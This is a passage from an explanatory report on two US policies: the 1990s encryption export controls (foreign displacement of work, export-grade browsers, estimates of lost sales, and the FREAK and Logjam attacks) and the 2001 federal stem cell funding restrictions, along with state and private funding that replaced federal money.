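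Companies had a legal reason to buy foreign work instead of sending Americans to do it. *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, a chapter of the Commerce Department's March 1998 annual report, explains that the December 1996 rules prohibited Americans without a licence from knowingly helping foreigners make controlled encryption, including by training them. In the mid-1990s, a bank representative had told the National Research Council that having even one American work on the bank's software in England might bring the software under US control.

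Companies also worked with foreign partners. The National Research Council described how an American firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, who would add the encryption and sell the result from abroad. In 1996, RSA announced a partnership to fund encryption research by Chinese government scientists.

In September 1998 the encryption subcommittee of the President's Export Council, an official advisory body, reported that the controls were driving many American companies into partnerships of this kind. It considered the partnerships legally risky but not illegal in themselves. It named German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli cryptography companies as beneficiaries, in findings that Hoffman and colleagues reprinted. This is good evidence that some displacement happened, though the subcommittee did not estimate how much, and some of its members came from the industry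 that wanted the controls relaxed.

Companies that moved abroad could still face export controls. Commerce Department official William Reinsch (1996) told the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* that all the major producers of commercial encryption restricted exports to some extent. According to a newspaper report quoted by McLellan (1999) in *Re: Australian Crypto?*, the Australian company Nexus said its country's signals intelligence agency had told it to expect a refusal for a product with a 448-bit key. The advantage of another country could lie more in predictable licensing than in looser controls. A German company might wait two or three months for a licence for a new product, but it knew the licence would come and could promise delivery to a customer in the meantime.

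### Products that filled a gap

Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is the best evidence that the rules created foreign competitors. German banks wanted customers to use their websites securely, but the export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers had only 40-bit encryption. Brokat sold software that ran alongside the browser and gave the connection 128-bit encryption. By 1998 it had 250 employees and, according to the President's Export Council subcommittee, half of the European internet banking market.

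Encryption brought in 10% or less of Brokat's revenue, but it was the reason banks chose the company, which then sold them other software. The subcommittee worried that foreign firms would use encryption in this way to win larger markets. Most of what Brokat gained would not show up in a count of encryption products.

Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a similar product called WebSecure. It redirected traffic from a browser with weak encryption through a separate program with 128-bit encryption. Nobody would have needed this feature if American companies had been free to export their browsers with strong encryption.

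On 31 March 1998 Netscape published the source code of its browser, after removing the encryption so that it could legally leave the country. According to Wolfe, nine Australian and three British programmers immediately formed a group to put strong encryption back, and had a Linux version, called Cryptozilla, ready in fifteen hours. This shows how easily a few people can undo an export restriction on software. But the work was small compared with writing a browser, and it was possible only because Netscape had published nearly everything else, so it does not show that the browser industry could have moved abroad.

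Richard Stallman, the American founder of the free software movement, urged European programmers to write a free replacement for the encryption program PGP because Americans could not export one. Werner Koch, a German programmer, released the first version of GnuPG in December 1997. Without the controls, a free replacement would probably still have appeared eventually, since PGP had become a commercial product, but its author might well have been American.

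### Work that would probably have happened anyway

Ylönen wrote SSH in 1995 at the Helsinki University of Technology, after an attacker had captured passwords on the university's network. He would presumably have written it whatever American law said, because he had a local problem to solve. By 1999 his company was listing freedom from US export restrictions among "six good reasons" to buy another of its products. Such advertising could easily give the mistaken impression that the controls led to SSH.

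Theo de Raadt started OpenBSD in Canada in 1995 after falling out with the developers of an earlier system over matters unrelated to export law. But being in Canada allowed the project to include strong encryption and distribute it worldwide, and the project kept its encryption work outside the United States. In 1999 its developers turned an early free version of SSH into OpenSSH.

It is hard to say whether SSLeay, a free implementation of SSL, counts as displaced work. According to Hudson's *SSLeay and SSLapps FAQ*, Eric Young wrote it from scratch using only public documentation, and Hudson prompted him to start. The notes to Young's 1997 release direct users to a server at the University of Queensland. An Australian who wanted strong SSL in 1995 could not simply download an American version, so the export controls made a new one more useful. But programmers often write free versions of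 popular protocols even when no law prevents them from getting the original.

OpenSSL began because Young and Hudson no longer had time to develop SSLeay after RSA hired them, according to Packt's *The history of OpenSSL*. Mark Cox, Ralf Engelschall, Stephen Henson, Ben Laurie and Paul Sutton took over the code, and OpenSSL (2018) dates their first release to 23 December 1998. The 2016 survey nevertheless lists OpenSSL as an Australian product, which shows that assigning a country to open-source software can be arbitrary.

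Much of the basic science was also foreign. Xuejia Lai and James Massey developed the IDEA cipher in Switzerland in 1990, two years before the 40-bit agreement. When the US government invited designs for a successor to DES in 1997, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad, and the government chose a Belgian one. Hoffman and colleagues themselves denied that the technology was "slipping away from the United States", arguing that many other countries already had the expertise.

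### Code that moved without its authors

One of the most famous examples involved little displaced research. In 1997 volunteers led by Ståle Schumacher, a student in Norway, scanned thousands of printed pages of PGP source code and corrected the resulting errors so that people outside the United States could use the program legally. This took a great deal of labour, but Americans had already designed and written the software, so the controls changed how it left the country.

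Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a version of Linux, kept programs with strong encryption on a separate server outside the United States. Anyone could download them, including Americans, because U.S. law did not restrict imports. The programs' developers did not have to move, though American contributors had to be careful about what they uploaded.

Both examples suggest that the controls did little to stop a determined person from getting strong encryption. They provide much less evidence about whether the controls changed who did the research.

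### Were foreign products as good?

Critics of the controls argued that foreigners could already buy equivalent products elsewhere. The government first replied that foreigners could not buy equivalents of the most important software. The Commerce Department and the NSA studied the market in 1995. They consulted 31 American embassies and bought 28 foreign products for NSA specialists to examine. They also sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies, but only 36 replied.

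Reinsch told the Senate that American companies had few serious foreign competitors in general-purpose software, such as word processors and databases with built-in encryption. He said they faced real competition from Britain, Germany and Israel in specialised security software, where local companies often held much of their home market. Some of the study's foreign sources believed that the US controls were encouraging local production.

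The National Research Council reached a similar view in 1996. It agreed with critics that there were many foreign suppliers and that probably hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption from the internet. But it thought that people would use encryption much more if it came with their ordinary software, and very few foreign companies offered that yet. The council therefore concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. It added that Americans were not using much encryption either, so export law could not explain all of the low use abroad.

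This is the most important finding in the dispute about displacement. Where foreigners had competing products, the restriction could shift work to them. In general-purpose software, it mostly left encryption weak or missing, and at least until 1996 nobody abroad supplied what was lacking. The Department of Commerce (1996) also reported that export controls in the United States and other major countries were slowing the growth of the international market.

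The National Research Council examined brochures and manuals for several foreign encryption products and found serious flaws. One British product used DES but let customers choose a key as short as a single letter or digit. Its manual recommended at least six characters, but the program ignored capitalization, so there were about 2.2 billion possible six-character keys, 500 times fewer than a 40-bit key length allows. A customer who followed this advice could have had less protection from a "56-bit" foreign product than from American export-grade encryption.

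The council did not conclude that American products were better. It cited a magazine reviewer, with no training in cryptography, who had tested eight popular American programs and opened the protected files of four of them in under two hours.

The Commerce Department's *Encryption (Section 742.15)* calls claims of widespread foreign availability inaccurate and says American encryption is superior "on the whole". It also quotes President Clinton's November 1996 order, which freed officials from having to consider foreign availability. One of his reasons was that courts could not review the question without exposing classified information.

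Wolfe, who taught computer security in New Zealand, replied that the claim of superiority was hard to rebut directly because the government had blacked out its analysis of foreign products in the public version of the study. But he thought outsiders could still assess foreign encryption themselves, and he argued that cryptographers anywhere could learn the same mathematics. IDEA was among the most trusted ciphers in the world, and the Russian cipher GOST had a 256-bit key. He also described two newer systems from New Zealand that nobody had publicly broken.

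Wolfe was right about the mathematics, but the British example shows that a good cipher does not guarantee a good product. He also dismissed as ridiculous the idea that foreign users would not bother to look for strong encryption. It was reasonable to assume that criminals and spies would look for it, but doubtful that other users would. By his own account, more than 80% of the software used outside the United States came from American companies.

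The claim that foreign and American security products were about equally good seems better supported than the claim that American products were superior. The National Research Council had no product to sell and found flaws on both sides, while the evidence for American superiority was secret. But the government had the stronger argument about general-purpose software. It had publicly described that market, and even its critics accepted that American companies dominated it.

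### Did the work return after 2000?

Some distribution of encryption software soon returned to the United States. Netscape published its encryption library as open-source software in 2000, so people abroad no longer had to restore the encryption code the company had removed. Debian began moving encryption into its main archive in 2002.

Whether development returned is much less clear. The American company Red Hat bought C2Net, the maker of Stronghold, in 2000, but the purchase did not necessarily move any programmers. Koch continued to lead GnuPG in Germany, and OpenSSH was still run from Canada. Americans could now contribute to these projects and had little reason to replace them. A good free library benefits its users wherever its developers live, so the work may stay abroad long after the reason for moving it has gone.

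RSA's American patent on its public-key system expired in September 2000, the same year as the export reform, which also makes the reform's effects hard to isolate. Until the patent expired, an American who wanted to distribute free software using that system needed the company's permission, while programmers abroad generally did not. The patent was therefore another reason to write encryption outside the United States, and its expiry may explain some of the American activity that followed.

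### What the counts leave out

The surveys do not provide a leakage rate, because they measure neither the American work lost to the controls nor the foreign work gained. The number of foreign products grew between 1993 and 1999, but so did internet use and electronic commerce, which would have increased demand for encryption under any export policy. Hoffman and colleagues proposed combining their data with economic measures to separate these effects.

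None of the surveys compared encryption products with security software that the controls did not cover, such as antivirus programs. If the foreign share of encryption products had grown much faster than that of antivirus products, the controls would be a plausible reason. The comparison would be imperfect, however, because companies such as Sophos and Data Fellows sold both kinds of product and could shift staff between them.

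Counts also give every product equal weight. The President's Export Council subcommittee, which thought the controls were doing real harm, warned that the number of foreign products did not accurately measure their impact. A free program that hardly anyone used could add as much to the total as Brokat's banking software, which had taken half of a market that American companies might otherwise have won.

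## What did the cryptography controls delay, and what did they cost?

The export controls probably delayed the general use of strong encryption by several years, inside the United States as well as abroad, though they did not keep it secret. Their cost is much harder to establish. Estimates of lost sales ranged from $160 million to tens of billions of dollars a year, and most came from trade groups that wanted the controls relaxed. The controls also did harm that became clear only in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could force modern browsers to use the weak encryption of the 1990s.

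### Why Americans got weaker encryption too

US information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so a company that wanted to include strong encryption had to give up a large market or maintain two versions of its product. According to the National Research Council, writing the second version cost less than manufacturing, marketing, supporting and updating it. A program that ran on 50 kinds of computer system could need 50 extra versions. Many companies therefore sold one version everywhere, with encryption weak enough to export.

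By February 1996, Netscape was selling a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and Canada, but far more Americans used the weaker version on its website because downloading was so convenient. That version had to be weak enough to export because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans could replace the module with a stronger one, but the council expected that many would not.

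Uncertainty about licences made some companies more cautious than the rules required. Products that only checked a user's identity were largely exempt, but one company told the council that it had removed all the cryptography from a product, including the identity checks. Kerberos, a system for proving who is using a network, included a small amount of code for keeping messages secret. Most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code, including the part that the identity checks needed. The council thought small companies without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

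Even the FBI, which supported the controls, told the council that they "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume of encryption products" sold in the United States.

Weak encryption abroad could also hurt American companies that did not sell software. In one case reported to the council, intruders at a multinational company's support office in China apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage. But a Chinese company owned the site, so it did not easily qualify for the licences that American-controlled offices could usually get.

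### Export-grade browsers and Server-Gated Cryptography

When a secure web connection begins, the browser lists the ciphers it supports and the server picks one. An export-grade browser listed only ciphers with short keys, so a German bank could not strengthen the encryption by improving its own server. Brokat and Baltimore Technologies addressed this problem with their add-on products.

When the US government relaxed the rules for banks, American browser companies introduced a workaround called Server-Gated Cryptography. (Netscape called its version International Step-Up.) The exported browsers already contained 128-bit ciphers but normally kept them switched off. Connecting to an approved bank switched them on:

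1. The browser opened the connection as usual and listed only its weak ciphers.
2. The bank's server sent its certificate, a digital document that proves a website's identity. Approved banks had a special kind, which only a few certificate companies could issue.
3. The browser recognised the special certificate and negotiated again, this time offering its 128-bit ciphers.

The export controls made an exception for banks, so the same browser could use strong encryption with a bank but only weak encryption with a bookshop. According to the Commerce Department's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, the exception covered the world's 100 largest banks and almost 70% of the world's financial institutions by September 1998. The government extended it to some other businesses at the end of that year.

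Ordinary browsers exported from the United States thus already contained the 128-bit code. For their users, the rules now determined only which websites could switch on strong encryption.

After January 2000, companies could ship strong browsers worldwide and any website could buy one of the special certificates. The certificates still helped visitors with old browsers, and some companies kept selling them at a premium for years.

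### How many people used strong encryption?

There is much less evidence about how many people used strong encryption than about how many products offered it.

The government's view appears in the record of a June 1999 hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002). William Reinsch of the Commerce Department conceded that 128-bit encryption was available and would soon be widespread if it wasn't already, but said that people used it much less than the number of products suggested. Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, said that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted. The NSA was unusually well placed to know because it intercepted communications, but it was also arguing against a bill to loosen the controls, and McNamara gave no figures in public.

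Even if the officials were right, low use does not prove that the controls were responsible. The National Research Council had pointed out that Americans did not use much encryption either. But the controls had weakened American products too, so American use does not show how much encryption foreigners would have used without the controls.

People might also have used strong encryption without asking for it. The council compared encryption to fax machines and the internet, which had existed for years before lower prices and greater convenience created mass demand. Including encryption in popular programs could have had a similar effect. If so, the controls were partly responsible for the low demand in the 1990s.

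Judging by Netscape's browser, the export controls delayed strong encryption for ordinary foreign users by about four years, except when they banked online. Americans could buy the 128-bit version by February 1996, but companies could not freely export such a browser until January 2000. Some people abroad got strong encryption sooner, through foreign add-ons or smuggled copies. Others got it later because they kept an old browser or used software such as Windows 2000, which initially needed a separate add-on for strong encryption.

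The rules of January 2000 almost immediately changed what companies could supply, but the use of strong encryption could rise only as people replaced their software. How much and how quickly it rose is uncertain. Measuring this would require comparing actual connections before and after the change, and the officials' testimony is a poor substitute for that comparison.

### How much did American companies lose?

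Trade groups produced or publicised most of the estimates of lost sales. The Software Publishers Association, which had negotiated the 40-bit agreement, cited a survey by the National Computer Security Association. The Business Software Alliance gave Congress a much larger figure in 1993, and the Computer Systems Policy Project published a forecast in 1995. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, made the broadest estimate in a 1998 report that the Congressional Research Service summarises.

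| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association | $160 million in 1993 | Known losses |
| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | Revenue "at risk" because companies could not sell software with DES or similar encryption worldwide |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion a year by 2000 | Potential sales of encryption products |
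| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion a year by 2000 | Potential sales of the computer systems that went with them |
| Economic Strategy Institute | $35–96 billion by 2002 | Lost sales, slower growth in industries that depended on encryption, missed savings from the internet, and indirect effects |

The estimates differ so widely mainly because they count different things. A known loss is a sale that a company believes it would have made. Revenue "at risk" can include sales to customers who never went elsewhere. Counting whole computer systems assumes that a customer who can't get the right encryption will buy everything from another supplier. Some customers could certainly do this. The National Research Council thought that Lotus Notes, which businesses bought so that their employees could work together, would not have been a viable product without encryption. But it is much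 less plausible that every customer would switch.

The council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The market was worth several hundred million dollars a year if it included only security products, and many tens of billions if it included everything that might contain encryption. Both figures are estimates of the whole market, not of what American companies lost in it.

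Individual lost sales were also hard to identify. A foreign customer who expected trouble with a licence might never invite an American company to bid, so the company would not know it had lost a sale. If the company bid and lost, the customer might have chosen another product because it was cheaper, not because of the export controls.

Licence records don't solve the problem either, because refusals don't capture everything the controls may have blocked. In the 1998 fiscal year the Commerce Department received 1,753 applications to export encryption. It approved 90% of them, worth about $2 billion, and refused 13, worth about $2 million. It returned another 165, worth about $378 million, without a decision. Companies had also told the council that they did not apply when informal discussions suggested they would be refused.

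Both sides had reasons to skew their figures. National security officials thought the industry considerably overstated its losses, and the Commerce Department saw no serious threat to American dominance of the software market. But the department was defending its own rules, and trade groups wanted those rules relaxed. Some individual companies, however, would speak to the council only in confidence, because they feared that criticism would hurt their next licence application.

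The $160 million figure seems the most useful because it is at least presented as a count of actual losses, although it reached the council through an interested party and leaves out customers who never called. The larger figures are better read as the value of business that companies feared losing. Nobody can check the Economic Strategy Institute's forecast against events, because it assumed that the policy would last until 2002. The forecast should also be treated with caution because it includes missed savings from the internet. Reinsch told the senators that the number of computers connected to the internet had grown from 5.8 million in January 1995 to 43.2 million in January 1999. Weak exported encryption did not prevent this rapid growth, though growth might have been faster with stronger encryption.

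None of these totals separates sales that American companies lost to foreign competitors from sales that nobody made. A German bank that bought Brokat's product instead of an American one still got strong encryption, although the American company lost a sale. When a foreign office used a word processor with weak encryption because nobody sold a better one, the American company may have lost nothing, but the customer went without protection. Estimates of lost American revenue can therefore be a poor guide to the effect on security.

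### FREAK and Logjam

Many servers still accepted export-grade encryption long after the law stopped requiring it. In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan, of the French research institute INRIA, and his colleagues announced FREAK, an attack that exploited this.

FREAK let an attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a server interfere with their negotiation so that the server used an export-grade key. Many browsers had bugs that made them accept this key when they should have rejected it. The key was 512 bits long, the most the 1992 agreement had allowed for the public-key part of a connection. Public-key systems need much longer keys than ordinary ciphers. By 2015, an attacker could break a 512-bit key and then read or alter the traffic.

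Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet for servers that still accepted these keys. On 3 March, 36.7% of the secure web servers whose certificates browsers trusted accepted them, as did 9.6% of the million most popular web domains. About a week later, the share of servers had dropped to 6.5%, but the share of popular domains was still 8.5%. The domains still exposed included those of the US Senate and the University of Michigan.

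The 36.7% figure exaggerates how much of the web was at risk. Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability* reports that the cryptographer Matthew Green gave a range of 5.2% to 36.7% and said that most of the affected sites seemed to belong to content distribution networks, companies that deliver other organisations' web pages. A few such companies could fix many servers at once, which would explain the sudden drop. The figure for popular domains is probably a better guide to what users faced. The scans counted exposed servers rather than victims, and an attack also required a vulnerable browser. Firefox and the Windows version of Chrome were safe.

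Logjam, another attack from 2015, worked against Diffie-Hellman, a method that two computers use to agree on a secret key over a public connection. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker could force a connection to use the export-grade version. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do most of the calculation once and reuse it. An attacker who had done this for the most common prime could downgrade connections to 80% of the servers that still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Only some secure web servers still supported it, so the 80% is not comparable with the FREAK figures.

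The old options that these attacks exploited existed because of the export rules. Mistakes by browser developers also contributed, and administrators had had fifteen years to switch the options off. Bhargavan warned in a talk that obsolete cryptography "can bite you decades later". None of the loss estimates from the 1990s included the harm from such attacks.

### Did the delay achieve what the government wanted?

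At the 1999 hearing, McNamara explained that the government most wanted to delay "ubiquitous" encryption, which would make ordinary traffic unreadable. She said the NSA was less worried about a single terrorist with strong encryption, because the government could find a way to deal with an individual.

Senator John Ashcroft objected that a terrorist group could buy encryption from Siemens in Germany and use it to communicate with people in the United States without breaking any American law. Reinsch agreed and said no policy could be airtight. Ashcroft's objection would be decisive if the controls were meant to stop determined people from getting strong encryption, but it is much weaker if they were meant to keep most traffic readable.

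But the controls had limited benefit even by the government's own standards. The council noted that major powers generally used their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect. The controls could delay strong encryption only for intelligence targets that depended on commercial products, such as smaller governments and less careful criminals.

The value of a delay also depends on what the government does with the time. Reinsch told the senators that the policy was meant to get the market to standardize on products that police and intelligence agencies could work with. This failed, and seven months later the government freed most retail encryption without requiring that it give those agencies access. The Justice Department's more modest plan was to fund an FBI centre that would help police deal with encrypted evidence. For the NSA, every extra year of readable messages presumably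 had some value in itself, but the public record does not show how much. McNamara offered to explain further in a classified briefing.

Judged by the government's own aims, the controls seem to have partly succeeded in delaying mass use and failed to promote key recovery. We can't tell whether the delay was worth its cost, because the benefits are secret and the industry's estimates are not good enough. In 1996 the council recommended that the government relax the controls gradually but not abolish them.

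## What did the 2001 stem cell policy forbid, and who paid for the work instead?

The stem cell policy that President George W. Bush announced on 9 August 2001 limited what research the federal government would pay for, but did not make any research illegal. Anyone with other money could go on making and studying human embryonic stem cells. Several states, led by California, eventually funded this research, and in 2007 they provided nearly three times as much for it as the federal government spent on it in 2008. But the first state money came four or five years after the policy, and it is uncertain how much research state funding added to the national total.

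### The rule of 9 August 2001

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, would support work on a cell line only if it met the conditions in NIH's *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research* (2001). Someone had to have started deriving the line before Bush announced his decision, at 9 p.m. Eastern time. Derivation starts when a scientist removes the inner cell mass, the cluster of cells inside a week-old embryo from which the line grows. By the time of the announcement, the embryo also had to have lost any chance of developing further. It had to be left over from fertility treatment, and its donors had to have given informed consent without payment.

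The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) ruled out federal money for making or using stem cell lines from newly destroyed embryos, for creating human embryos for research and for cloning them. The decision applied only to federal funds, though some states had their own restrictions. Louisiana, for instance, prohibited research on embryos from in vitro fertilisation.

Bush correctly presented the decision as the first federal funding of research on these cells. Whether it was also a restriction depends on what it is compared with. The Congressional Research Service's 2013 briefing *Stem Cell Research* describes guidelines that NIH issued in August 2000, under President Clinton. These would have allowed grants for work on lines of any age, provided that someone else had paid to derive them from surplus fertility embryos. NIH took applications until March 2001, but the new administration postponed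 the first review meeting that April, and NIH (2001) withdrew this part of the guidelines in November.

The 2001 policy expanded federal funding compared with what the government had spent before, but it excluded every stem cell line created after the deadline, which the Clinton guidelines would not have done. The comparison with the Clinton guidelines is more useful for measuring displacement because it is based on what scientists could have done without the policy. However, no grant was ever made under those guidelines.

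### The older ban on destroying embryos

Even before 2001, researchers could not use federal money to derive new embryonic stem cell lines. Since 1996, Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the annual budget of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH. It forbids the department to pay for creating human embryos for research, or for research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury or death" beyond what the law allows for fetuses in the womb.

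When scientists isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, NIH asked whether the amendment also covered research on the cells. The department's chief lawyer, Harriet Rabb, answered in January 1999 that it did not. The law protected embryos, which she took to mean organisms that could become a human being if implanted in a uterus, and stem cells could not. NIH could therefore pay scientists to study the cells, but someone else had to pay for the step that destroyed the embryo.

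The 2001 policy added a second limit on top of this one.

| Could federal money pay for it? | Guidelines of August 2000 (never used) | August 2001 to March 2009 | Guidelines of July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving a new line from an embryo | No | No | No |
| Research on a line begun before the 2001 deadline | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | Yes, if NIH approved the line |
| Research on a line begun after the deadline | Yes, with conditions | No | Yes, if NIH approved the line |

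The federal government had never funded the derivation of human embryonic stem cell lines. The biotechnology company Geron had funded the work at the University of Wisconsin and Johns Hopkins University that produced the first human embryonic stem and germ cells in 1998. A donor who paid a laboratory to derive a new line in 2004 was therefore not replacing a federal grant. The policy did make the new line less useful, because no American scientist could study it with federal money, and this may have discouraged some laboratories from deriving lines.

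### Why 78 lines became 21

Bush said more than 60 suitable lines existed. NIH's registry originally listed 78, but many turned out to be unavailable or unsuitable for research, and federally funded scientists ended up with 21. The wording of the rule may explain part of the difference, because a line qualified once a laboratory had begun to derive it, and cells at that stage might never grow into a stable population.

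About a dozen laboratories were using the existing lines in 2001, some in Australia, India, Israel and Sweden. The 21 usable lines were made with 1990s techniques, and scientists found them harder to work with and less genetically stable than newer ones. Some scientists also thought transplant treatments would eventually need many more lines to suit patients with different immune systems.

Other laboratories kept making new stem cell lines throughout this period. A Harvard researcher later searched the scientific literature and found at least 783 lines made from embryos left over from fertility treatment. Federal grants could support 21 lines, less than 3% of that number.

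### Separate laboratories

Groups that worked on newer stem cell lines could not use federal money for the work, even indirectly. If a federal grant had paid for a microscope, nobody could use it on a line from 2003. The same restriction applied to supplies and staff time. Groups often had to build a second laboratory with other money and keep separate accounts for it, although they already owned much of the equipment.

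As the Congressional Research Service points out, these groups could otherwise have spent the money on research. A dollar from a state or a donor therefore bought less science than the federal dollar it replaced, at least until the second laboratory was finished. Budget comparisons will overstate how much of the work survived. The arrangement also favoured universities with rich donors over small laboratories that depended on federal grants.

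### The moral case for the policy

In *The President's Radio Address*, Bush (2001) argued that extracting stem cells destroys an embryo and with it "the potential for life". Some people said that such a small cluster of cells was not yet a human life, but he quoted an ethicist's reply that we all started our lives that way. Government funding for research on new lines, he said, would encourage laboratories to destroy more embryos. The embryos used for the existing lines had already been destroyed, so scientists could study those lines without adding to the harm. The government would also spend $250 million that year on research using stem cells from adults, animals, placentas and umbilical cords.

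This argument depended on the deadline. If NIH had agreed to fund research on any line that someone else had derived, a laboratory could have destroyed embryos in the expectation of federal grants to study the cells. Setting the deadline in the past removed that incentive.

Opponents of embryo research disagreed about whether the policy was strict enough. In *Bush Blocks Stem Cell Funding That Would Destroy Embryos*, David O'Steen of the National Right to Life Committee praised Bush for having "acted to save the lives that he could". Southern Baptist ethicists told Baptist Press they were disappointed that the government would now pay for research on cells from destroyed embryos.

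These arguments support two different aims, and displacement affects them differently. If the aim was to keep taxpayers from paying for or encouraging the destruction of embryos, the policy could succeed even if laboratories destroyed just as many with other funding. But O'Steen's praise implies that the aim was to save embryos, and in that case the policy was less successful with every embryo that a state or private project used instead.

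In April 2004 more than 200 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Bush objecting to the second aim. About 400,000 frozen embryos were in storage after fertility treatment, and the members argued that most would probably be destroyed if couples could not donate them to research. The objection is strong if what matters is how many embryos survive, but weaker against someone who thinks it wrong to use an embryo as research material whatever would otherwise happen to it. Bush's remark that noble ends "do not justify any means" suggests he held something like this view.

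### The scientists' objections

Most of the scientific criticism concerned the quality and number of the lines. Patient groups objected immediately after the speech. The Alliance for Aging Research, for example, published a statement that night titled *President Bush Fails Leadership Test on Stem Cell Research* (Perry, 2001). The House members also reported that scientists found it hard to attract newcomers to a field whose funding looked so uncertain. If so, part of the damage would be that some people never entered the field.

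In July 2004 the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, replied for the administration that scientists should first exhaust the potential of the eligible lines. He announced a national bank to store those lines, but critics pointed out that it would not supply any new ones.

The most telling criticism came from Elias Zerhouni, whom Bush had appointed to run NIH. In 2004 he conceded that more stem cell lines might well speed up some research, and said that the president's position rested on moral beliefs. In March 2007 he told a Senate hearing that he could not see how research could keep its momentum with the lines NIH was able to fund. He also said the claim that adult stem cells held as much promise as embryonic ones did "not hold scientific water". Zerhouni had an interest in a larger role for his agency, but he was contradicting the president he worked for.

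Congress twice passed bills to widen the funding, and Bush vetoed both. In June 2007 he instead ordered the government to support methods of making similar cells without destroying embryos.

### Repeal and the lawsuit

President Barack Obama revoked the policy on 9 March 2009. NIH received about 49,000 comments on its draft of the new rules, which took effect that July. The new rules dropped the deadline but kept the requirement that lines come from surplus fertility embryos, and they added detailed conditions on consent. For instance, clinics had to explain every option to the donors, and researchers could not influence the decision to create embryos.

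Clinics had not generally followed such detailed procedures before 2006, so some lines that had been eligible under Bush might no longer qualify. NIH set up a group to review how donors of older embryos had given consent. NIH did not approve four lines from Wisconsin's WiCell institute that federal grants had supported under the old policy until April 2010.

Opponents of the research sued soon after the new rules appeared. They argued that deriving a stem cell line and studying it were parts of the same research, so the Dickey-Wicker amendment prohibited federal money for both. On 23 August 2010 a federal judge agreed and stopped the funding. His reading would have ruled out even the research Bush had allowed. NIH told its own scientists to halt eight projects, most or all of which used lines from before the 2001 deadline. The Scientist reported that more than $50 million in existing grants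 could not get their annual renewals.

An appeals court suspended the order after 17 days. It later accepted the government's view that "research" could be read to cover only the work done on the cells after derivation, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013. By then NIH's new registry listed 200 lines. But bills to write the new policy into law had failed, so a later president could change it again.

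### California and the other states

In November 2004, California voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion for stem cell research and created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) to spend it. CIRM (2026) dates its first grants to about 2006. Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey also began funding research on human embryonic stem cells in 2005 or 2006, and Maryland and New York followed in 2007 or 2008.

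The states wanted to fill a gap in research funding for the good of science, but also to keep scientists and biotechnology companies from leaving for other states or countries. A state trying to keep them may increase research at home partly by attracting people who would otherwise have done it elsewhere in the United States.

The available figures mix different periods and purposes, but they give an idea of the scale.

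| Source of money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, human embryonic stem cells | $88 million | Fiscal year 2008 |
| NIH, all stem cell research | $938 million | Fiscal year 2008 |
| All US states, human embryonic stem cells | $250 million | 2007 |
| California's Proposition 71 | $3 billion | Authorised in 2004 |
| Donors to Harvard's stem cell institute | About $50 million | By 2006 |

California alone would have spent more than three times as much per year as NIH did on these cells in 2008 if it had spread its $3 billion evenly over ten years. This comparison somewhat overstates the states' spending because their programmes also supported other kinds of stem cell research, and a laboratory may spend a grant over several years after the state announces it.

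How much federal money were the states replacing? NIH's spending after the repeal gives a rough indication. Its regular spending on human embryonic stem cells rose from $88 million in 2008 to $123 million in 2011, an increase of 40%. Its spending on all stem cell research rose by 26% over the same period. If spending on human embryonic cells had grown at that slower rate, it would have reached about $111 million, so the repeal seems to have added only about $12 million a year by 2011. (Money from the economic stimulus of 2009 added another $63 million over two years.)

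On these figures, the states provided far more money than the federal policy took away. But federal spending in 2011 is not a reliable guide to what NIH would have spent in 2004, because after eight years under the policy fewer American scientists may have been ready to apply for grants, and some had an alternative to embryonic cells that had not existed earlier. The states also could not replace federal money in the years before they had programmes.

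Because the field received little federal money, it also had little federal regulation of how scientists obtained and used new lines. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, published voluntary guidelines in April 2005. They recommended that every institution set up a committee of scientists, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public to review proposed experiments, and that nobody pay donors for embryos or eggs. Two years later, an international society of stem cell scientists modeled its rules on these guidelines and CIRM's regulations. Work that moved to state funding therefore did not have to be less carefully overseen, although institutions could choose not to follow the voluntary guidelines.

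### Private money

Private funding is harder to total than state funding because donors and companies do not have to report what they spend on a particular kind of cell. Vakili and colleagues cite indications that private funding increased in some states because of the federal policy. Some of it would have existed without the policy, since Geron had already funded the 1998 discoveries.

Companies could also withdraw their money quickly. In January 2009 Geron got permission for the first trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells, in patients with recent spinal cord injuries. It treated four patients. In November 2011 it abandoned its stem cell programme to concentrate on cancer, and cut 38% of its staff to save $25 million a year. None of the patients had suffered serious side effects, but none had improved. Another company, Advanced Cell Technology, had meanwhile begun testing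 embryonic cells against two conditions that cause blindness.

### Did state money lead to more publications?

Vakili and colleagues divided the states into three groups: the five that began funding in 2005 or 2006, the two that began in 2007 or 2008, and all the others. They counted each group's papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2011. The trends were similar until about 2007. After that, publications rose steeply in the states that had funded research early and fell in those that never did. Maryland and New York fell behind at first but recovered once their programmes began. California ended up with 30% of American publications in the field and Massachusetts with 12%.

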